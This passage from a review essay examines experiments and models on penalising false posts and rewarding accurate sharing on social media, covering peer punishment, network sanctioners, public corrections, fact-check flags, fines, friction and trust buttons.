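Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first stage and from 74% to 82% in the second, but it lowered average earnings. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first stage and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant.

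Punishment's effect varied widely around these averages. In the first stage, it cut earnings by 44% in the worst cluster of similar conditions (from 0.78 to 0.44) and raised them by 43% in the best (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second stage, the largest loss was again 44%, but the largest gain was 29% (from 0.63 to 0.81). These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, since Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between conditions account for a little over a third of the variation in punishment's effect, and chance could have produced the rest.

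They then trained a statistical model on data from the first stage and used it to predict how groups in the second stage would do with punishment, given how similar groups had done without it. The model explained 53% of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, and that of 500 members of the public explained 5%. None of these 553 people predicted more accurately than the model.

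To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues scrambled each one in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature of the game | Effect on earnings when players can punish | Increase in prediction error when scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | Positive | 60% |
| Money starts in the project and players choose whether to withdraw it | Positive if they can withdraw any amount, negative if they must withdraw all or nothing | 18% |
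| More rounds | Positive only if players can chat | 11.5% |
| Players can also reward each other | Positive | 4.6% |
| Higher return on contributions | Positive | Very small |
| Tokens the target loses per token the punisher spends | No clear effect | Close to zero |

Letting players see what others earned mostly made other features less helpful. It weakened the benefit of longer games with chat and made the all-or-nothing version of withdrawal worse. Players may be discouraged when they see free riders doing well, or retaliate when they see who punished them, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

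The null result for penalty size in the last row of the table is surprising because designers of penalties spend much of their effort on size. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a weakness of the model. A null result for fines between members of a small group also does not carry over to fines from a platform, where size has an obvious role in the sharing rule.

Chat probably helps because players can agree on what they expect of each other and who deserves punishment. Neighbours in a messaging group can do this too, but the audience of a viral post cannot, and its members will not interact repeatedly as the players did over 30 rounds. Punishment looks even less promising on social media if the contribution is restraint, meaning not sharing a doubtful post. Users then start out contributing fully because they have shared nothing, a post is all or nothing, and everyone can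 see how many likes it earned. That resembles the combination in which punishment did badly. If the contribution is the effort of checking, however, users start out having contributed nothing, and the situation no longer resembles that combination. The experiment therefore gives reasons to expect peer punishment to work better in small groups that talk, but it cannot predict the effect on a platform.

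### When people disagree about the offence

In a public-goods game, the computer displays every contribution, so players cannot dispute who gave 3 tokens and who gave 18. Users of a social platform, however, often disagree about which posts are false. Someone who attacks a true post may sincerely believe they are defending the truth, and so engage in antisocial punishment without ill will.

A hypothetical user has 100 followers, of whom 80 share the user's politics and 20 do not. The user posts a falsehood that flatters their own side, and 10 allies and 18 opponents doubt it, for a total of 28. The next day the user posts a true story that embarrasses their own side, and 40 allies and 2 opponents doubt it, for a total of 42. If every doubter is equally likely to reply angrily, the true post attracts one and a half times as many angry replies as the false one.

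In the sharing rule, peer punishment of this kind has a false-positive rate above its detection rate, so any penalty that deters known falsehoods also deters known truths. Harsher replies would make this worse, because users would learn to avoid stories that displease their friends. Laboratory penalties for false messages avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which messages are false. A trust or distrust button also avoids it if its users judge well.

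### Sanctioners in a network

Even if users agreed about what was false, those willing to say so might be in the wrong part of the network to contain it. *Containing misinformation* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2024) examines this with a mathematical model of three kinds of user: those who share a true story, those who share a false rival to it, and sanctioners, who criticise anyone sharing the false one. The table gives what the user in each row gains from meeting the user in each column.

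| | True sharer | False sharer | Sanctioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True sharer** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **False sharer** | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| **Sanctioner** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Jones and colleagues' model, users gain from meeting people who agree with them, because such people like and repost what they share. False sharers gain twice as much from each other as true sharers do, which represents the wider reach of false news. A false sharer who meets a sanctioner loses 4 units of payoff. Sanctioners never change their behaviour, so their payoff does not matter and is set to zero.

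At each step, each of the other users copies one of their contacts, excluding sanctioners. The probability of copying a given contact is proportional to e^(0.5π), where π is that contact's average payoff, so a user is about 1.65 times as likely to copy a contact who averages 2 as one who averages 1.

Suppose first that everyone can meet everyone, that a fraction s of the population are sanctioners, and that the rest divide equally between the true and the false story. Each of those two groups then makes up (1 − s)/2 of the population. The average payoffs are

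true sharer: (1 − s)/2 + s = (1 + s)/2

false sharer: 2 × (1 − s)/2 − 4s = 1 − 5s

True sharers do better if (1 + s)/2 > 1 − 5s, which simplifies to s > 1/11, or about 9%. More people then copy them, so true sharers meet each other more often, and their lead grows until the false story dies out.

The equal split at the start matters a great deal. Let t be the fraction of non-sanctioners who begin with the true story. The condition becomes

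s/(1 − s) > (2 − 3t)/5

With t = 0.5 this gives 9% again. If t is above two thirds, the right-hand side is negative and the true story wins without sanctioners. On Twitter in 2020, a tiny minority of users posted most of the links to fake news, so if everyone met everyone, the model would predict that fake news dies out without sanctioners. Fake news survives on real platforms partly because people do not meet at random.

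Jones and colleagues therefore placed their users in networks, where each can meet only their own contacts. They simulated a square grid of 900 users, a "small-world" network of 900 (tight clusters with a few long-distance links) and part of the Twitter follower network with 404,719 accounts. They placed sanctioners at random. Sanctioners had to make up about 20% of the small-world network, 23.5% of the grid and 27.5% of the Twitter network (about 111,000 people) for the true story to have an even chance of ending up in the majority. These shares are two to three times the 9% needed in the first case.

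Clustering explains the difference. If 10% of users are sanctioners and a person has four contacts, the chance that none of the four is a sanctioner is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A false sharer whose four contacts all share the false story earns 2 on average, twice what a true sharer can earn. Replacing one of the four with a sanctioner would cut this to 0.5. Where there happens to be no sanctioner, false sharers keep copying each other and form an echo chamber. In the simulations, echo chambers appeared within 100 steps, and in the longest runs they barely changed for more than a million steps, with only people at the edges switching sides. True sharers can also form echo chambers when they are in the minority.

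*Spatial Games of Fake News*, a 2022 preprint by Jones, Pauls and Fu, estimated that recruiting the best-connected users could achieve the same success with a fifth as many sanctioners. In the published article, success on the Twitter network meant breaking the paths along which the false story spread, which sanctioners on the most connected accounts did when they made up less than 5% of users. But sanctioners in the model pass on nothing, so they blocked the true story as well. The remaining users were left alone or in pairs with whatever story they had started with, and the true story won about half the time however many sanctioners there were. On the small-world network, where nobody has many more connections than anyone else, choosing the sanctioners' positions hardly helped. Jones and colleagues expect better results if sanctioners also share true news, but they have yet to model that.

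The payoffs are invented, as in the government models of the previous section, but the gap between networks and a fully mixed population persisted when Jones and colleagues tried other values. They also worked out mathematically what happens when payoffs influence imitation only slightly. In that case, a penalty stronger than 4 lets true news gain a foothold when sanctioners make up a fifth of the population or less. As the penalty approaches zero, sanctioners have to make up about half of the population.

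A more doubtful assumption in the main model is that sanctioners never make mistakes. It is simple to relax in the fully mixed case. Suppose a fraction m of the sanctioners have things backwards, so that they cost true sharers 4 and give false sharers 1. With an equal split at the start, the condition for true sharers to do better is

s/(1 − s) > 1/(10 − 20m)

If a quarter of sanctioners mistakenly punish accurate sharing instead of misinformation, the share of the population who must be sanctioners rises from 9% to 17%. If 40% do, it rises to 33%, and if half do, no number of sanctioners is enough. This is a form of the antisocial punishment seen in public-goods experiments.

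The model also assumes that sanctioners never tire or fear retaliation, but Nikiforakis found that people do. Jones and colleagues suggest that fact-checking bots built on language models could sanction users instead. Retaliation wouldn't deter a bot, but the model still depends on users caring what the bot writes.

### Reputation and public correction

Survey experiments suggest that people expect to lose standing by sharing falsehoods. In *Why do so few people share fake news?* (2022), Altay, Hacquin and Mercier reported four experiments with 3,656 participants. A source that shared one fake story among several real ones lost more trust than a source gained by sharing one real story among several fake ones. This held even when the fake story suited the participant's politics. Most participants said someone would have to pay them to share a fake story, and more said so when their reputation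 was at stake.

That asymmetry favours deterrence, because a few good posts do not make up for a bad one. But someone who has already lost the trust of careful readers has less to lose from the next false post, and may be better received by an audience that does not mind. These findings come from surveys, however, and on a real platform a follower may not notice that a repost is false or remember who shared it.

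*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021), the best-known field experiment on how people behave after a public correction, studied 2,000 Twitter users who had posted false political news. Using accounts that looked like those of ordinary people, the researchers replied publicly to these users with a link to a fact-check. After the correction, the users retweeted news from lower-quality and more partisan sites, and their retweets contained more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

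Pennycook and colleagues' private messages, which asked Twitter users about one headline without accusing them of anything, had the opposite effect on the users' news sources. Mosleh and colleagues think that a public correction shifts a person's attention from accuracy to social concerns, such as embarrassment or the urge to retaliate. That would also explain why the change appeared in retweets, which take one click and little thought.

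The experiment measured only the people who received a correction. Others who read the exchange may have learned that the story was false, and Jones and colleagues cite studies in which corrections by ordinary users reduced false beliefs. A reply can therefore be worth writing for its audience even if it makes its target behave slightly worse. But a reply seems to fail as a punishment. In the network model, each meeting with a sanctioner makes sharing falsehoods less attractive, but the corrected users in the experiment responded by sharing worse material.

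The corrections in that experiment came from strangers. In later work, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues varied the relationship between the correcting account and the user. Users were more likely to engage with a correction if the account had followed them and liked three of their tweets the day before. Belonging to the same political party made no detectable difference. Engaging with a correction may only mean arguing with it, so the result doesn't show whether friendlier critics would lead people to share fewer false posts.

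## Experiments that penalise false posts

Laboratory experiments can penalise false posts without the disputes over truth that complicate punishment between users. The penalties range from a label marking a post as false to a loss of real money.

### Flags in a voting game

In *Moderating (Mis)information*, Meyer, Mukherjee and Rentschler gave 180 students a reason to lie to each other. In each round, a group of five voted on whether a hidden jar was brown or purple, with both colours equally likely. Every member earned 50 experimental francs (145 to $1) if the majority chose the right colour. Each member also had a private number p between 0 and 100, and earned p francs if brown won the vote or 100 − p if purple won, whatever the true colour.

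When the jar was brown, a member with p = 10 still wanted purple to win, because a purple win paid 90 francs and a brown win only 60. Everyone with p below 25 always wanted purple, and everyone with p above 75 always wanted brown. About half of all members could therefore gain from misleading the others and did not need to know the jar's colour themselves.

Before voting, members could buy a report on the jar's colour. According to the instructions in the journal version, *Moderating (mis)information*, they could buy up to nine units of information, each of which raised the report's accuracy by 5 percentage points from a base of 50%. Five units cost 13 francs and gave a report that was right 75% of the time. Members then chose whom to follow, and could post, truthfully or not, how many units they had bought and which colour they had seen.

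Groups played under one of three checking arrangements:

- Members could pay 5 francs to check any post they saw.
- The computer checked each post with a probability of 20%.
- The computer checked posts at random and members could also pay for checks.

Every check was accurate, and its result appeared on the post before the vote. In half of the sessions this flag was the only consequence. In the other half, the computer also checked everything a caught liar posted in the next two rounds.

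Without any checks, 41% of posts were false. All the arrangements reduced this share, and the combination of paid and random checks reduced it most, by 22 percentage points, to about 19%. Members posted nearly as often as before, so true posts must have become more common. The two extra rounds of checks did not reduce the false share further.

The 41% comes from separate sessions that the same laboratory ran at about the same time with the same instructions. The comparison is reasonable, though weaker than one based on random assignment. Only 12 groups played under each combination of checks and consequences. The statistical tests also treat every round as an independent observation, even though the same five people played 17 or 18 rounds together, so they overstate how certain the smaller differences are.

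Paid checks also improved the votes. Groups that had them chose the right colour about as often as groups that could post only the truth, and they earned more than unmoderated groups even after paying for the checks. Checks of posts chosen at random by the computer did not improve the votes on their own, although they covered a similar proportion of posts. Paid checks probably worked better because members spent their francs on posts that might change their vote.

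### Why closer scrutiny added little

Meyer and colleagues conclude that a harsher penalty was no better at deterring false posts, but no participant lost money under either penalty. The harsher one added checks, which raised the detection rate for two rounds without changing the cost of being detected. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of larger fines.

The extra checks were also a weak deterrent. If only the computer checks posts, a member who lies whenever they are not under scrutiny can do so for five rounds on average, including the one in which they are caught, and is then certain to be checked for two rounds. They can therefore lie in about five of every seven rounds. In the other two they can stay silent without penalty, and members did post slightly less under this rule.

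The flag may already have provided most of the deterrence, since a lie in this game is useful only if other members believe it, and a flag discourages that. Members also kept the same identifying letter throughout a stage, so others could remember who had lied and stop following them. The automatic checks even benefited liars who reformed, by certifying their next honest posts for free.

In groups that relied on paid checks, the extra scrutiny increased the share of posts that were false. Meyer and colleagues call this result puzzling and do not explain it.

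Whether a flag hurts a liar depends partly on whether it identifies them. In *Web of lies* (Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera, 2021), more than 2,000 people passed numbers along short chains. In the main version, the first of three players drew a number between 1 and 30 and reported it to the second, who reported to the third, who made the final report. Players were instructed to report the true number, but each earned 5 cents times the number in the final report.

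Letting the last player click a button to see the original number cut the share of groups that ended with a false report by 22 percentage points. When the computer automatically revealed the number in most groups, the reduction was not statistically significant. First players lied just as much in both cases. They had some cover because the original number showed that somebody had lied, but not which of the two earlier players. Checking worked better in further versions that made the liar's identity clear. Adding bystanders who lost money from false reports did not help.

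### Losing real money on a false share

Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, imposed a financial penalty for sharing false messages in an experiment with 201 students. A sender, representing a news outlet, chose how accurate a message would be. An accuracy of q cost the sender 10(2q − 1)² dollars, which is nothing at 50%, $2.50 at 75% and $10 at 100%. A receiver saw the message and its accuracy, then decided whether to share it. The receiver gained $10 for sharing a true message and lost $10 for sharing a false one. The sender earned $10 if the message was shared, whether or not it was true. One of the 20 rounds, chosen at random, counted for payment.

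A receiver who cares only about the average payoff should share any message that is more than 50% likely to be true. Real receivers were more cautious. Without competition or fact-checking, they shared 12% of messages that were 50% accurate, 44% of those at 60% and 90% of those at 70%. The possible loss therefore deterred them from sharing many messages that were more likely true than false. Even so, 24.8% of the messages they shared were false, because senders chose an average accuracy of only 74.3% and receivers could not tell which messages were false.

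Rentschler and Samad then tried two remedies. In the first, two senders competed for a receiver who could share only one message. Average accuracy rose to 81.1%, and the proportion of shared messages that were false fell by 7.2 percentage points. In the second, a fact-checker examined a quarter of messages and deleted any false ones it found, and the sender then had to pay for a new message. The proportion of false messages fell by 6.3 points, but senders did not choose significantly higher accuracy. With both remedies, the proportion fell by 9.1 points, which was not reliably better than either alone.

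The fact-checker removed false messages but hardly deterred anyone from producing them. Deleting a quarter of the false messages would by itself lower the false share from 24.8% to 19.8%, close to the 18.5% observed. A sender who chose 75% accuracy had a 6.25% chance of having a message deleted and paying another $2.50, an expected penalty of about 16 cents. Raising accuracy to 80% would have cost $1.10 more. Losing the receiver to a competitor cost a sender the whole $10. This suggests that lost reach can be a powerful penalty, but the receivers in this game saw each sender's exact accuracy and earned nothing from sharing falsehoods. On a real platform, competition for an audience that enjoys false stories could encourage false posts instead.

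People on real platforms may also not know how reliable their own sources are. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 295 students in Tokyo in 2025. Senders saw a coloured ball that hinted at which of two urns a computer had picked. The hint was right 80% of the time for reliable senders and 20% for unreliable ones, but senders did not know which kind they were. Staying silent gave a 40% chance of winning 200 yen. Sharing the hint raised the chance to 80% if the hint was right and cut it to 16% if it was wrong. In another version, the chance depended on whether a receiver liked or disliked the message. The receiver had a separate hint that was right 80% of the time.

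Senders could learn from the receivers' reactions. In the first ten rounds, unreliable senders shared about half of their hints and reliable senders about 70%. Some sessions continued for another ten rounds. In those rounds, reliable senders shared 76% of their hints when accuracy determined the prize and 82% when likes did, while unreliable senders shared 36% and 51%. Asako and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two versions, so the gap between 36% and 51% may be due to chance.

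Sharing in this game gives a sender at least as good a chance of the prize as staying silent if the hint is at least 37.5% likely to be right, since 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.16 = 0.4. By that standard, reliable senders should have shared more than 90% of the time. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain their silence, because the stakes were chances of a fixed prize. Asako and colleagues attribute it to people learning too slowly from feedback and choosing somewhat erratically. A platform that fined false posts might likewise silence careful users who underrate their sources, while some careless users kept posting.

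Neither experiment had a version without the loss, so they cannot show how many false shares the loss itself prevented. Experiments with truth warrants come closer to that comparison. A truth warrant is a voluntary stake that sharers lose if a judge finds their claim false.

### Flags and fines

A flag lowers the audience's trust in a post. Flags worked in the voting game because liars needed the other members to believe them. A flag does little to a creator who is paid per view if people keep watching, or to a partisan whose allies distrust the fact-checker. A fine directly penalises the person who shared the post, so it can affect both if the platform can collect it.

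Mistakes do less harm with flags. An honest user whose post is wrongly flagged loses some credibility, which a correction may restore, but keeps their money and account. Flags are therefore safer where the false-positive rate is high, and fines make more sense for claims that a judge can settle with confidence.

### Penalties alongside rewards for engagement

Platforms that pay users for attention reward false posts that attract it. In *Tokenization of social media engagements increases the sharing of false (and other) news*, Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023) tested whether a penalty could offset such a reward. They asked about 1,500 Americans which of 15 COVID-19 headlines they would post. Five headlines were false, five were true and neutral, and five were true but strongly partisan. Some participants first imagined a platform that awarded points for likes, shares, comments and views, which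 users could sell for money. Some of these participants also read that users would lose half a point for posting misinformation or hate speech.

Rewards alone raised willingness to share false headlines by 9.1 percentage points compared with a group that read about neither rewards nor penalties. Rewards combined with penalties raised it by 3.6 points. About 30% of all participants later answered questions about the rules incorrectly, and when they were excluded, the 3.6-point increase shrank to 2.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The penalties therefore offset more than half of the increase caused by rewards, and possibly all of it.

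Averaged across all the reward groups, rewards raised willingness to share by 16 points for neutral true headlines, 14 for partisan true headlines and 6 for false headlines. Sharing discernment improved, although people were also more willing to share misinformation.

The effect is surprising because the penalty was so small. In the version that spelled out the exchange rate, ten likes earned one point and a false post lost half a point, so five likes offset the penalty. Participants who calculated their points should have almost ignored it. More likely, participants took the sentence about misinformation as a reminder to consider whether a headline was true, or as a sign that the platform disapproved of false ones.

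### From intentions to clicks

Alizadeh and colleagues assigned the scenarios at random, so their survey can show whether a described rule changes what people say they would do, but not how people behave after a false post has earned them real money or after they learn how rarely the platform catches anyone.

In an experiment on French Facebook users, far fewer people shared false claims than said they wanted to. Just before the 2019 European elections, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2020, *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*) showed 2,537 people two false claims by politicians from the far-right party Rassemblement National. One was that 87% of French laws come from European directives. A third of participants also had to read a fact-check, another third could choose to read it, and the rest saw only the claims. Across the three groups, 302 people said they wanted to share the claims on their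 Facebook page, but only 82 of them clicked the share button when it appeared. An unexpected second button then asked them to confirm, and 21 did.

Fact-checks reduced stated intentions to share by 27 to 31% and clicks on the first button by about 45%. Without a fact-check, 14.7% of participants said they wanted to share the claims and 4.6% clicked. The figures were 10.2% and 2.6% with a compulsory fact-check, and 10.8% and 2.5% with an optional one. In this case, stated intentions changed in the same direction as clicks but greatly overstated how many people would share.

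Only 39% of those who had the option chose to read the fact-check. Henry and colleagues used personal characteristics to predict how often each person would have shared without that option. People who declined to read the fact-check clicked to share 60% less often than predicted, and those who read it 39% less often. Knowing that a fact-check existed seems to have discouraged sharing. These participants faced no fine, but some may have worried about their reputation if friends found the fact-check too.

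### A small cost on every post

An extra click is an example of friction, a small cost on sharing anything. It differs from a penalty for falsehood, as adding a cost k to the earlier sharing rule shows:

b > (1 − q)dF + qeF + k

With the earlier values, the expected fine was 3 for a known falsehood and 0.2 for a known truth, but friction reduces the user's gain by k in both cases. Friction therefore stops the posts that users gain least from sharing, whether or not they are true. A k of 0.1 will not deter a spread seeker who gains 20 from a post, and software can do the clicking.

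In the French experiment, about a quarter of participants sharing the false claims continued at each step. At least as large a proportion dropped out when sharing the fact-check. Of the 218 who wanted to share it, 53 clicked the first button and 7 clicked the second. Everyone faced the same buttons, so some of the drop may reflect people who never seriously intended to share.

Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, assigned the extra click at random. During the 2022 American midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 Twitter users two true and two false political tweets and invited them to retweet one. With no intervention, 30% shared a true tweet and 28% a false one. An extra click cut false sharing by 3.6 percentage points and had no detectable effect on true sharing. This result is better than expected from the formula, perhaps because users cared less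 about the false tweets or used the pause to reconsider.

A penalty with no detectable effect on true sharing could still reduce it enough to do harm. In the earlier hypothetical feed, a 3.6-point fall in false sharing would prevent about 7 false shares, while a one-point fall in true sharing would prevent 98 true ones.

Other interventions had larger effects. A link to a fact-check of the two false tweets cut sharing of false tweets by 13.6 points, but also cut sharing of true ones by 7.8. A message asking people to think carefully because a lot of false news was circulating cut sharing of false tweets by 11.5 points and raised sharing of true ones by 8.1. Part of that rise may be because participants could share only one tweet, so someone who rejected a false tweet could share a true one instead.

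Guriev and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to these choices. In the model, the effects come mainly from users thinking more about their reputation and from the added effort of sharing. Changes in what users believed to be true explain almost none of the effects, even for the fact-check. This is consistent with the behaviour of the French participants who shared less without reading the fact-check, though the split between causes depends on the model's assumptions.

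### The designs side by side

The effects in the table are changes in percentage points unless stated otherwise. They have different baselines and are not a ranking.

| Experiment | What a false sharer risks | Detection | Judge | Effect on false posts | Effect on true posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, paid and random checks | Losing influence over the vote | 20% chance, plus paid checks | Computer | Share of posts down 22 | Probably more of them |
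| Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera, optional check | Exposure of the lie, but not of the liar | Last player decides | Last player, who sees the true number | Groups with a false final report down 22 | Not applicable |
| Rentschler and Samad, fact-checking | $10 for the receiver, a second payment for the sender | Certain for the receiver, 25% for the sender | Computer | Share of shared messages down 6.3 | No clear change in willingness to share |
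| Asako and colleagues | A lower chance of a cash prize | Certain when accuracy sets the prize | Computer or receiver | No version without the loss | Reliable senders share too little |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, rewards and penalties | Half a hypothetical point | Described as certain | Not specified | Up 3.6 compared with neither | Up in every reward group |
| Henry and colleagues, optional fact-check | Possible embarrassment | Both claims checked | Journalists | Share clicks down from 4.6% to 2.5% | Not tested |
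| Guriev and colleagues, extra click | A moment's effort | None needed | Nobody | Down 3.6 | No detectable change |
| Guriev and colleagues, fact-check link | Possible embarrassment | Both false tweets checked | PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation | Down 13.6 | Down 7.8 |

Only the version of Asako and colleagues' experiment that used likes and dislikes regularly penalised people for sharing something true. A receiver whose own hint was wrong would usually dislike a correct message, which gives a false-positive rate of roughly 20%. Reliable senders shared about as often in that version as when the computer judged their messages without error. But they never learned which dislikes were mistaken, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a penalty they know is unjust.

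## Experiments that reward accurate sharing

A platform can also pay people for sharing true posts. If it pays r for each one, a user who gains b from sharing a post and believes it is true with probability q expects to gain b + qr. If the user knows the post is false, q is 0 and the expected gain is still b, so the payment gives no reason to withhold it. If the user is unsure, the payment adds a reason to share. A reward can therefore raise sharing discernment without preventing any false shares. To reduce false shares, the platform also has to penalise them or pay people for holding back, unless true posts take up time or space that false ones would have filled.

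### Training people to share true headlines

In their experiment on training habits, Ceylan and colleagues asked 601 people, recruited online, whether they would share each of 80 headlines. One group won 5 points for every true headline they shared and also for every false one they didn't share. A second group won points for the opposite choices, and a control group received neither points nor feedback. Everyone then decided whether to share each of 16 new headlines, as they normally would on Facebook, without earning points.

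| Group | True shared, training | False shared, training | True shared, afterwards | False shared, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | 72% | 26% | 66% | 24% |
| Rewarded for misinformation | 48% | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| No reward | 45% | 19% | 43% | 24% |

Clearer Thinking reran the analysis and found that the article mistakenly gives 40% instead of 43% for the control group's true headlines afterwards. Some effect sizes also looked miscalculated, but the overall pattern held.

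After the rewards ended, discernment was 42 percentage points in the group trained for accuracy and 19 in the control group. The whole difference came from the trained group sharing more true headlines. It shared false ones as often as the control group did, and somewhat more often during training, although the rules rewarded people for withholding them. Ceylan and colleagues present the increase in sharing as an advantage because platforms depend on engagement, but the rewards did not reduce the sharing of misinformation.

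The researchers interpret the lasting improvement as a habit, partly because the rewards had not changed people's stated goals. All three groups rated the importance of sharing truthful information at about 6.5 out of 7. Results from the group rewarded for sharing misinformation cast some doubt on this. If 80 rewarded choices are enough to form a habit, this group should have stayed undiscerning. They shared more of everything, but their discernment afterwards was 21 points, about the same as the control group's. The accuracy group may instead have learned what the researchers wanted, or kept thinking about accuracy. Participants saw the unrewarded headlines in the same session, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next day.

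The points were worth very little. The researchers told everyone, including the control group, that they had won 345 points and qualified for a $20 lottery, so participants' choices had no effect on their chance of winning money. Participants did not know this during training. If a platform could get the same result with points, it would not need a large budget.

The paper's earlier studies link strong sharing habits to poor discernment, but this result depends heavily on how one measures discernment. In the second study, strongly habitual sharers shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while weakly habitual sharers shared 13% and 3%. Using a measure based on odds, Ceylan and colleagues call the weakly habitual sharers 1.9 times more discerning. However, the gap between true and false headlines was larger for the strongly habitual sharers, at 16 percentage points against 10. Clearer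 Thinking illustrates the difference between the measures with two people who each see 8 true and 8 false headlines. The first shares 2 true and 1 false, and the second shares 5 true and 4 false. Both have a gap of 12.5 percentage points, but the odds ratio is 2.3 for the first person and 1.7 for the second. The study's percentages are also predictions from a statistical model, and the "weak" group has a habit score below the lowest possible score.

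### Paying people to judge accurately

Paying people to recognise true news is easier than paying them to share it, but better judgement may not lead to better sharing. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. Participants judged whether each of 16 political headlines was accurate and said how likely they were to share it. Some could earn up to $1 for correct judgements, but their answers about sharing did not affect their pay.

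In the first experiment, the payment raised the average number of correct judgements from 10.4 to 11.0. The improvement came mainly from true headlines that favoured the other party, 52% of which people rated true with payment, compared with 38% without. Across the four experiments, the payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines.

Sharing discernment improved in the first experiment but not in the other three. When Rathje and colleagues pooled the data, the improvement was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is consistent with people often sharing for reasons other than accuracy.

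The second experiment also paid some participants to predict which headlines members of their own party would like. This increased their willingness to share headlines that suited their party, whether true or false, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The same happened when participants could also earn money for judging accuracy correctly.

Accuracy payments also have a limited effect on people who sincerely believe a false claim. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 short political statements based on social science findings that few people would know, and reversed half of them to make them false. They asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to share the statements they thought were true and discard the rest. In the first study, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct choice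 and lost 10 cents for each mistake. The second study raised the amount to $1.50.

Even when accuracy was rewarded, participants treated statements that suited their politics differently from those that didn't. 66% of this gap remained in the first study and 78% in the second. With $1.50 at stake, participants still shared 45% of the false statements that suited their politics, compared with 51% when accuracy did not affect their pay. On average, they gave up 57% of the bonus they could have earned.

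In a third study, people could discard a statement without gaining or losing money. In one version, sharing a true statement earned 50 cents and sharing a false one cost $1.50, so people could expect to gain by sharing only if they were more than 75% sure it was true. In another, a true statement earned $1.50 and a false one cost 50 cents, which lowered the threshold to 25%. Partisan differences shrank by 39 to 44% in the first version and by 27 to 36% in the second. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistakes. The statements were deliberately unfamiliar, which made the test hard, but posts that fact-checkers have not yet examined are often unfamiliar too.

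### Money and followers

Platforms could reward users with a larger audience instead of money. *Does incentivization promote sharing "true" content online?* (Kapoor, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) compared the two rewards among 908 people in India, who used a mock platform called Meshi for three days. On the first day, they saw five posts and sharing had no consequences. On each of the next two days, they saw ten posts, and one group gained 10 rupees for each true post they shared and lost 4 for each false one. The other group gained 100 imaginary followers for each true post they shared and lost 40 for each false one.

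The two groups shared almost exactly the same number of true posts. The number of false posts did not differ significantly, although an additional analysis of proportions slightly favoured money. Followers may work as well as money, or neither may have had much effect. Either explanation is possible because the study had no group that continued without incentives.

Kapoor and colleagues also report a very large increase in the number of true posts shared after the incentives began. This is poor evidence that the rewards worked, because participants saw five posts beforehand and 20 afterward. Someone who ignored the incentives would still have shared about four times as many true posts in the second period.

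The payments also encouraged guessing. Sharing a post that is true with probability q earns 10q − 4(1 − q) rupees on average, which is positive if q is above 2/7 (about 29%). Someone who shared every post, half of which were false, would earn an average of 3 rupees per post. To discourage people from sharing posts that are more likely false than true, the penalty has to be at least as large as the reward.

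### Trust and distrust buttons

Nobody can check every post on a large platform before handing out rewards. Globig and colleagues added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike" so that users could judge the posts themselves. They tested this in six experiments with 951 participants; three of the experiments were smaller replications.

The first experiment showed 100 posts, half of them false, to about 100 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The average participant trusted 19 of the 50 true posts and 9 of the 50 false ones, and distrusted 9 true posts and 25 false ones. Participants distinguished true posts from false ones less well with likes and dislikes, giving about 6 more likes to true posts than to false ones and about 3 more dislikes to false posts than to true ones.

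New participants then chose which posts to share, and after each share saw how many earlier participants had reacted to the post in a given way. In the second experiment, each person saw only one kind of reaction. In the third, each person saw both trusts and distrusts, both likes and dislikes, or no reactions. The sharing rates in the table are calculated from the averages that Globig and colleagues report.

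| Experiment and feedback | True posts shared | False posts shared | Discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: none | 32% | 24% | 8 |
| Second: likes | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Second: dislikes | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| Second: trusts | 39% | 22% | 18 |
| Second: distrusts | 41% | 24% | 18 |
| Third: none | 26% | 25% | 1 |
| Third: likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% | 4 |
| Third: trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% | 10 |

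Trust feedback clearly improved discernment, and the result replicated. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the type of feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in discernment between participants. Globig and colleagues describe the result as less misinformation with no loss of engagement, which is true in the second experiment when trust feedback is compared with likes or dislikes. In the third, participants who received trust feedback shared more false posts than anyone else, and their discernment improved because they shared even more true ones.

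In the earlier hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 200 of them false, the rates from the third experiment imply 50 false shares without feedback and 62 with trusts and distrusts. True shares would rise from 2,548 to 4,018, so the false proportion of all shares would fall from 1.9% to 1.5%. This is an improvement only if the benefit of the extra true shares outweighs the harm of the extra false ones.

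Participants also rated how accurate each post was, and trust feedback made these ratings slightly more accurate in three of the four sharing experiments. In the second experiment, the average error was 47 on a 100-point scale with trust feedback and 51 with likes or dislikes, compared with 50 for someone who answered 50 every time.

### How trust feedback changed decisions

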